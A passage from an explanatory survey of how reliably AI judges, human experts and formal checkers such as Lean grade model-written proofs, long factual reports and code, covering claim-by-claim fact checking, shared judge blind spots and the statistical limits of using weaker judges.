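Mathematical proofs are a good test of the gap between checking an answer and producing it because people write them in two forms, one hard to check and one easy. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check because they leave out steps the writer considers obvious. A grader has to decide whether each omission is acceptable or a flaw in the argument, which may mean working out the missing step. One of the marking guides in *QEDBENCH* (2026), for example, allows a missing step if a specialist would find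 it trivial.

Experienced human judges seem fairly confident when deciding whether a proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they marked model-written proofs correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. AI graders do less well than human judges, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts scored 435 solutions by three models from 0 to 7. The best AI grader, which had reference solutions and marking schemes, differed from the experts by an average of 0.926 points per proof. When it was used to pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a basic correct-or-incorrect judge and 4.62 for selection by human scores. An error of nearly a point does little harm when choosing a good attempt, but it is too large to certify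 that a proof is complete.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), AI grades correlated with human grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But these figures compare average grades for 14 models, and averaging lets errors on individual proofs cancel out. The paper recommends using the AI grader alongside human checking when individual grades must be accurate.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) took correct solutions to problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad and inserted mistakes that should each lose particular marks. Two human experts' grades on the resulting 48 solutions had a correlation of 0.89, and no AI grader in the study matched that level of agreement. *QEDBENCH*, which covers university-level proofs, likewise reports that standard AI judging correlates poorly with expert judgement.

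Reference answers help, as they did with the finance questions in the previous section. When AI graders in *RefGrader* (2025) saw only the problem and the proof, most of their wrong grades were off by one point. They did substantially better with a set of reference solutions and several grading steps.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular program among mathematicians for checking formal proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". The kernel, the part of Lean that applies these rules, requires no information about what the theorem means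 or why the proof works.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read with care. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of formal mathematics.)

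The people who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled without errors and that it proved exactly that statement. They also ran several independent programs to check the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. That kernel could not have found the proof itself, and the hypothesis had been open for 167 years.

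Using several checkers guards against bugs in Lean itself, whose kernel has had at least one. Different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

### What someone still has to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's formal version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would compile. A misstatement that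 was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass Lean's check.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Mathlib already contained the formal statement in 2025, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so nobody had written it to fit the later proof, and experts had examined it carefully. Other statements require much more reading to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

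OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 had less checking, and some errors got through. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The three withdrawals count only mistakes that someone found and OpenAI could not repair, so three in 722 is not the error rate.

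A wrong sign is obvious once someone points it out, but to find it, a reader has to reach that line and redo the calculation. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers had none.

Even a paper that comes with valid Lean code may have an unchecked main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a judge that approved the paper because its code compiled would have checked only the corollary.

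### How several weak checks add up

Most answers have no formal version, but a judge can combine several imperfect checks. If each check passes a false claim with probability 0.3, regardless of the earlier results, four checks will all pass it with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for a person reviewing a model's claim. A running score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the probability that a false claim would pass. One failed check ends the review. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1 divided by the error rate they will tolerate, which is 100 for an error rate of 1%. If a false claim would pass each check with probability 0.3, the score is about 37 after three passes and 123 after four, so the reviewer accepts after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most the tolerated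 error rate, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

The rule also allows for mistakes by the reviewer. Suppose they carry out each check correctly 90% of the time and, in the worst case, pass the claim whenever they make a mistake. A false claim then passes a check with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the reviewer needs five passes instead of four. But a true claim also has to pass all five checks, and even if the model answers every question properly, the chance of that is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁵, or 59%.

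A reviewer also needs grounds for the figure of 0.3. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement in advance, so that the model cannot steer the review, and checks requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check misses the problem with probability 0.95. Bringing the chance of a false acceptance below 1% would take 90 random checks, so checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker. Random checks save work when many of the possible checks would reveal a single error, as in Freivalds' test.

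An AI judge has no such guaranteed figure. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model reviewed the first model's answers. For some pairs of models, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not.

The calculation above doesn't hold when all the checks miss some of the same errors. Suppose 20% of false claims contain an error that none of the checks can detect, and each check independently misses 12.5% of the other false claims. A single check still passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3 of all false claims. Four checks together pass 0.2002, about 25 times the 0.0081 calculated above, and adding more checks cannot bring the figure below 0.2.

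AI judges share blind spots. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Davidson and colleagues compared two models from different companies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on stock market data. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions at over twice the rate expected by chance. Kenton and colleagues computed a reward by asking one judge eight times, which evens out random errors but not the judge's misconceptions. Even the independent checkers of the Riemann proof all relied on the same formal statement, so people had to read it.

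Tests of computer code can miss errors too. Someone might test a sorting program on a hundred lists, none of which contains the same number twice. A program that wrongly deletes duplicates would pass every test.

Tests can also reject correct programs. If a task has many acceptable solutions, whoever writes the test has to think of all of them. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that are good at judging a given solution still leave out valid ones when they list the acceptable solutions themselves. A test based on such a list would reject the missing solutions every time it ran.

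## What do judges miss in long, detailed answers?

An answer of several pages can be almost entirely right and still contain a wrong date or an invented source, or omit a necessary warning. Judges overlook many of these faults, because a single grade has to cover dozens of claims and fluent writing can outweigh a wrong detail. Checking the claims one by one usually finds more errors, but it also flags some correct claims as wrong and can't find what an answer leaves out. Human experts struggle with long answers too, so the labels that researchers use to test judges may be wrong.

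### Fifty claims, one verdict

Suppose an answer contains 50 factual claims, two of them false. A judge examines every claim, has a 70% chance of catching each false one, and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. On average, it judges 47 of the 50 claims correctly, or 94%. If its decisions are independent, it catches both errors 49% of the time, only one 42% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. On average, it also wrongly flags 2.4 true claims (5% of 48) and correctly flags 1.4 false ones, so about 63% of its flags are mistaken.

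Combining these flags into one verdict is even harder. A judge that rejects any answer with at least one flag rejects 99% of answers like this one, but also 92% of answers in which all 50 claims are true, because the chance of no false alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is ½(1 + 0.077 − 0.008), or about 0.53, barely better than guessing. To accept 90% of flawless answers under this rule, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of true claims.

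Tolerating a few flags doesn't help much, because an answer with two errors gets 3.8 flags on average and a flawless one gets 2.5, while the count varies by chance by about 1.5 between answers. Over hundreds of answers this variation averages out, so the same judge could show which of two models makes more errors.

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 900 reports from nine commercial "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find. Each system averaged between 25 and 87 checkable statements per report, and an AI checker marked an average of about two to nine of them as wrong. OpenAI's system averaged 46 statements, with 2.7 marked wrong and another 8.2 that the checker could neither confirm nor refute.

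Errors also tend to come late and in clusters. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models on prompts that each contained five related questions. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth, and a run of mistakes made another mistake more likely. The end of a long answer therefore needs the most careful reading, but human readers may pay it the least attention. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims in a report and less well after that.

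A judge can give the whole answer one grade instead of adding up flags, but then the quality of the writing can sway it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this by inserting four true statements into the reasoning that accompanied each answer. Almost all the judges then approved fewer answers. The paper concludes that smooth reasoning had been leading judges to accept wrong answers.

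Telling the judge to give more weight to substance may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that decides public procurement disputes. The official examiners praised the style of the models' written judgments but found wrong or non-existent legal provisions in them, and no model passed the written part. GPT-4o also graded the papers, using criteria from the examiners' documents. The criteria gave 30 of 100 points to legal provisions and only 10 to language, vocabulary, clarity and general style, but GPT-4o's marks still often diverged from the examiners'.

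People miss errors in short answers as well as long ones, so length alone does not explain the misses. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people who read wrong AI answers judged them correctly 54% of the time when the answers were medium-length, 31% when they were long and 25% when they were short. Very short answers may give readers too little to check.

### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checking replaces the single grade with many small decisions. Suppose an answer about a baker called Maria Keller says, "She opened the shop in 1962 and sold it to her brother ten years later." A checker works through five steps:

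1. Split the answer into claims: she opened the shop in 1962, she sold it to her brother, and the sale came ten years later.
2. Make each claim self-contained, so that it makes sense alone. The last one becomes "Maria Keller sold her bakery in 1972".
3. Find evidence, for instance in an encyclopedia or through a web search.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
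5. Combine the decisions into a score.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged only 111 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 claims each. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58%.

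Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker, which estimated the models' average scores with an error of less than 2%.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but research reports often don't. SAFE, a method that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It runs several searches for each claim and judges the claim by the snippets in the search results.

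When Huang and colleagues tried SAFE on research reports, it labelled only 55.9% of the sentences correctly. It tended to label true claims unsupported when no snippet confirmed them. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds, searches them for details and looks for more documents if necessary. It reached 83.4% accuracy with the same underlying model. It cost $1.16 per claim, or $58 for a 50-claim report. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

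DeepFact-Eval checks whole sentences and marks one unsupported if any part of it fails, which avoids mistakes in splitting. *ElementCheck* (2026) also keeps sentences whole and checks particular elements within them, partly because the work of finer checking grows quickly with length. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, splits sentences into claims and weights them by risk, whereas FActScore weights them equally.

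### Mistakes made while splitting

Nobody has a rule for how finely to split an answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". A checker can split this into one claim per state, but it could also extract "California exists". Counting trivial claims like this raises the share of supported claims without making the answer more accurate.

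Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may turn a false statement into a true one while splitting it, so the answer gets credit for a claim it didn't contain. Such changes seem rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. VetScore's developers found problems in 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them barely changed the scores.

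Adding context to a claim can also make it fail because of an unrelated mistake. If "she sold it in 1972" becomes "Maria Keller, who trained in Vienna, sold her bakery in 1972", a mistake about Vienna makes the claim about the sale fail too. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that a simple method of adding context added unnecessary facts to 9.6% of claims, compared with 1.7% for SAFE's method.

Even accurate splitting helps only if the evidence is specific enough. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves verdicts when the checker has evidence matched to each small claim and labels those claims reliably. With coarse evidence or unreliable labels, splitting can make no difference or do harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also calls the results mixed and finds no proven condition under which splitting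 a claim preserves its truth.

There is still good evidence that scoring an answer claim by claim reflects the number of errors better than grading it as a whole. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and produced four increasingly false versions of each. The mildest version of an answer about American independence moved the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The worst also put the colonies under Spanish rule. Methods that split answers into claims and compared them with the correct answer tracked the increase in errors better than judges that graded whole answers. The paper also cites an earlier test with 2,400 corrupted answers, in which AI judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

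### True claims, misleading answer

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. It does not measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Reports with similar precision can also contain very different numbers of supported claims. In Wang and colleagues' results, the checker confirmed about 76% of the statements in DeepSeek's reports and 77% in Gemini's, but DeepSeek had 19 confirmed statements per report and Gemini had 67.

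Measuring recall requires a list of what the answer should have included. SAFE's developers instead used a target number of claims, the median number that a group of models produced. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that the behaviour of models can't show how much a good answer should contain. The researchers extract facts from documents on the topic, and an AI judge rates each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Their weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

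For example, a list about a medicine might contain the dose (weight 1), a dangerous interaction (0.8) and the year of approval (0.2). One answer gives the dose and the year, and another gives the dose and the interaction. Both cover two of the three facts, but their weighted recalls are 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 and 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. The measure depends on the AI judge's ratings and on documents that may omit facts.

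Jafari and colleagues report that models generally have higher precision than recall. All six models they tested did on biographies and on a varied set of writing tasks, but three of the six had higher recall on a third set, LongFact.

An answer can also mislead by presenting only one side where the evidence conflicts. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) looks for such gaps by drawing questions from the background documents and comparing the documents' answers with those in the model's text. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that even when many facts survive, losing caveats or counterevidence can make them misleading.

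True statements can also mislead when they are told in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) broke summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled them and had a model retell them as a smooth story. In one original story, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she leaves him and later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, her going out with John seems to provoke the violence, though every event happened.

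FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, distinguished the accurate stories from the shuffled ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The same model did better when it judged each story as a whole. Its AUC of 0.64 was the best among the existing methods but still low, and it fell to 0.59 when the shuffling was slight. Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a checker that also compares the order of events with the source, and it beat the other claim-based methods by over 8%.

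Other claims are true only in context. If a travel guide says that a museum is free on the first Sunday of the month, a splitter that extracts only "the museum is free" turns a true sentence into a false claim. Claims can also depend on an earlier error. If a biography credits someone with a novel they did not write, the claim that the novel sold well may be true of the book but does not belong in the biography. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant", so that they did not count as supported.

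### Grading the parts and grading the whole

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) compared the two ways of grading on the work of research agents, models that search for information over many steps and then write a report. The researchers collected records of agents' work and had a language model insert one error at a chosen place in each, such as inventing a finding, citing a source that does not support a claim, dropping a condition from a search or repeating an earlier search. Two annotators confirmed that the error was present, that the original did not contain it and that the edit had caused no other major fault. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered records, with 140 errors in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools such as search and 200 in the final report.

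Each judge rated the original and the faulty version separately and succeeded only if it rated the original higher. The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. A tie counted as a miss, so these figures do not mean that judges preferred the faulty version. A judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 every time would have a success rate of 0%, which was Qwen3-32B's result on reasoning.

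As the judge, GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of those where a claim was unsupported by the agent's sources or cited the wrong one. The judge can see a wrong tool choice in the record of the agent's steps, but it can find a bad citation only by comparing the claim with its source.

The researchers then had four judges grade one step or passage at a time, using the same kind of list of criteria. These are the percentages of errors detected:

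| Judge | Reasoning, as a whole | Reasoning, by step | Report, as a whole | Report, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |

Grading by parts was better at catching errors confined to one place, such as repeated searches, missing evidence and poor expression. It also did better on incomplete coverage, perhaps because the edit had thinned out one passage. Grading the whole worked better for reports that drifted off topic and for agents that summarised their findings without identifying what was still missing. In both cases, a single step can look reasonable on its own.

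The gains from grading by parts may be smaller in practice. In the experiment, the judge received the edited step or passage directly, but a judge grading a real report would have to examine every passage and might wrongly mark down some sound ones, as in the example of the 50 claims. The experiment did not measure this because one version in every pair contained a planted error.

The judge was even less accurate when it had to score the original above four to seven faulty alternatives at once. Developers face the same task when they use a judge to select the best of several attempts.

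### When the experts are wrong

Huang and colleagues also measured how reliable human labels are for research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received reports on them from AI systems and picked the three they felt most confident checking. The students then labelled about 40 important or risky claims per report.

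A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences, for instance by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The true ones were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they labelled only 87 of the 143 test claims (60.8%) correctly.

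Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so marking every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes involved planted errors. The students' 60.8% accuracy is not an estimate of how well they would judge ordinary claims in a report, because the test deliberately used mostly false ones.

Huang and colleagues then let AI checkers challenge the labels in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

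1. A checker labels the claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
2. An auditor, here the student who labelled the claim, compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and accepts whichever case is stronger.
3. Accepted changes become the new labels, and only then do the researchers score the checker against them.

The students did not know how good each checker was, and the researchers warned them that both the checkers and their own labels contained errors. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger checker in each round. (The "four rounds" in the paper include the unaided one.)

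The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these counts:

| Before the audit | Number of claims | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student and checker both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, checker wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The checker alone was right on 104 claims and the students alone on 87, but together they were right on 115. The students accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. The improvement does not seem to come from looking at the claims a second time, because the students corrected none of the 16 claims that the checker also got wrong. Those 16 also show the procedure's main weakness, which is that when the checker and the current label share an error, no dispute arises and the auditor gets no new evidence.

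Audits take less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. For the main test set, the unaided round took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last. Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors handle most later updates. They want experts to re-audit the labels once more than 5% have changed, because repeated changes could pull the labels towards the tendencies of particular models.

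Against the students' first labels for the hidden claims, a judge that made no mistakes at all would have scored only 60.8%.

Older test sets have a milder form of the same problem. DeepFact-Eval, an AI checker, agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from AI answers. When experts reviewed the disagreements, they often sided with DeepFact-Eval, which raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' checker agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. An expert with AI assistance re-examined 20 disputed statements and found that the checker had been right on 70% of them.

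These reviews could only raise the checkers' scores, because they covered only disagreements and left shared mistakes undetected.

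## Does a stronger judge close the gap?

A more capable judge usually grades a fixed set of answers better, especially when it replaces a weak judge that worked without help. Much of that advantage can disappear when the judged models improve too, because most answers are then correct and the remaining errors are harder to catch. No judge can recover a fact that is in neither its prompt nor its training. Stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which limits how much a stronger judge or a panel of judges can help.

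### Replacing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues ran a test that changed the judge and nothing else. Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough guide to its capability), had written programs for 976 competition problems. A 35-billion-parameter model from the same family graded them, and then a 122-billion-parameter judge graded the same programs. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. These are the macro-F1 scores:

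| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 122B judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.661 | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| Program and its author's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.113 |
| Program and a critic's first assessment | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.001 |
| Program and a full debate with the critic | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.004 |

The larger judge was much better than the smaller one when they saw only the program, but its advantage almost disappeared when they also saw a critic's assessment. The critic was itself a 122-billion-parameter model, so the smaller judge could use the opinion of a model that size.

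Part of the larger judge's 0.140 advantage came from the wording of the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge's score on programs alone rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while the larger judge's fell from 0.801 to 0.788. This reduced the larger judge's advantage to 0.042. Developers should therefore try a different prompt before paying for a larger judge.

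The researchers also tried replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a newer one of the same size. The newer model got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out its scores.

### Small judges with the answer in front of them

Size matters less when the judge has a reference answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on questions about mathematics, science and common sense. Each judge graded 64,824 answers from two models, with the correct answer in the prompt. It gave either a one-word verdict or a verdict after reasoning at length. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for the judges in one family, Qwen3:

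| Parameters | One-word verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| 4 billion | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 8 billion | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 14 billion | 89.5 | 87.9 |

Increasing the judge's size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised its score on one-word verdicts by almost 20 points, but going from 4 to 14 billion added only 2. With reasoning, going from 4 to 14 billion added almost nothing. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.2% and beat the larger Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

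The type of question made a larger difference. The best judges were right about 92% to 97% of the mathematics answers but only 76% to 80% of the answers from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it had time to reason.

These accuracies make the judges look better than they are, because many of the answers were correct. On one set of school mathematics problems, the two judged models answered 95.5% and 82.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89%.

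Some of the stronger judges were much harder to sway. When a prompt told the judge to be lenient, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3 14B's fell by 0.1 points. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

Which judge is stronger also depends on the task. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the 16 judges on right-or-wrong verdicts, at 89.6%, but came ninth at scoring conversations. Its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same size trained to reason at length, reached 0.57.

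A more expensive judge is not always more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cheaper and more expensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already graded. It compared each model with Jev, a low-cost judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons with the cheaper models and in 4 of 27 with the more expensive ones. OpenAI's cheaper model cost 29 times as much as Jev, and its more expensive one 233 times as much. However, Google's and DeepSeek's expensive models were older than their cheap ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of capability.

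### When most answers are correct

All these experiments held the answers fixed. In practice the judged models also improve, which alone can make a judge's rejections less reliable.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens when it grades 1,000 answers from each of three models:

| Correct answers | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
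|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 350 | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| 900 | 90 | 70 | 56% | 96.4% |
| 990 | 99 | 7 | 93% | 99.7% |

The judge is the same in every row, with an AUC of ½(1 + 0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80. But when 90% of the answers are correct, more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

Catching more errors would barely help. If the judge rejected all 100 wrong answers in the middle row, 90 of its 190 rejections (47%) would still be mistaken. To bring that share back to 12.5% while still catching 70 wrong answers, it would have to reject only 10 correct answers instead of 90, which means lowering its false rejection rate from 10% to 1.1%.

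This favors larger judges, because Lu and colleagues found that they reject fewer correct answers. But the example also assumes that judges catch a better model's errors as easily as a weaker model's, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the errors that strong solvers make. If the judge accepted 60% of the wrong answers in the middle row instead of 30%, 69% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

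The judge also understates the difference between good models. It approves 84% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time, so a five-point difference in accuracy becomes a three-point difference in approval.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can even give the better model the lower score when the models it grades are right on every question the judge gets right.

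Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more. The judge marks the extra 5 wrong but approves the 15 wrong answers it shares with A, so A scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks those 15 wrong and approves only the 5 shared errors, so B scores 85. B is right on 95 questions and A on 85, but the judge ranks A higher.

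Real models do not fit this pattern perfectly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark ten leading models on a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which Llama itself answered 79% of the questions correctly. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

Even a judge that is usually right can rank two models in the wrong order. If a judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time, a model's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, a developer can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

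### How many expert labels a judge can save

Developers can correct a judge's bias by having experts check some answers. Suppose a judge approves 84% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 500 answers from the same model and find that the judge's approval rate on those is 6 points too low. Adding the 6 points gives an estimate of 90%. The estimate has no systematic bias, but its precision depends heavily on the 500 labels.

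Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many expert labels a judge can save in this way. Let b be the judged model's true score and A the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. If ½ ≤ A ≤ b, the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

The share of expert labels that a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. For right-or-wrong verdicts, ρ is the Matthews coefficient from the first section. With n expert labels and no judge, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) is proportional to 1/n. Adding unlimited judge verdicts can at best multiply that variance by 1 − ρ². A developer with a judge therefore needs at least (1 − ρ²)n labels to match the precision of n labels without one, so the share saved is at most ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed ½ under their condition.

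When the model is right 90% of the time, the judge in the base-rate example is right in 88% of its verdicts, so it meets the condition. Its ρ is 0.49, so ρ² is 0.24, and the developer needs about 760 labels instead of 1,000.

Even a judge that catches every wrong answer can be subject to the limit. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. It rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and ρ² is 0.44. If the judge and the model became more accurate at the same rate, ρ² would approach ½ without reaching it.

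The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict. (A slightly weaker version of the limit covers judges that give scores.)
- The method of combining labels and verdicts must be free of systematic bias.
- The method does not use the content of individual questions to predict where the judge will fail.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model.

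The last assumption can fail when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a completed Sudoku. The limit also applies only to measuring a model's overall score, not to picking the best of several answers. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and only when a leading model graded a much weaker one. A stronger judge can therefore beat the limit while it is ahead of the model it grades, but it doesn't help with a new model that has caught up.

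*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare how different models solved problems that they all got right, and used the comparisons to predict the models' performance on harder problems. The average squared error of these predictions was lower by a factor of 5.3 than that of assuming each new model was as capable as the average earlier one. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Across mathematics and science, the comparisons did no better than that assumption in four of the ten periods tested.

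### What no judge can recover

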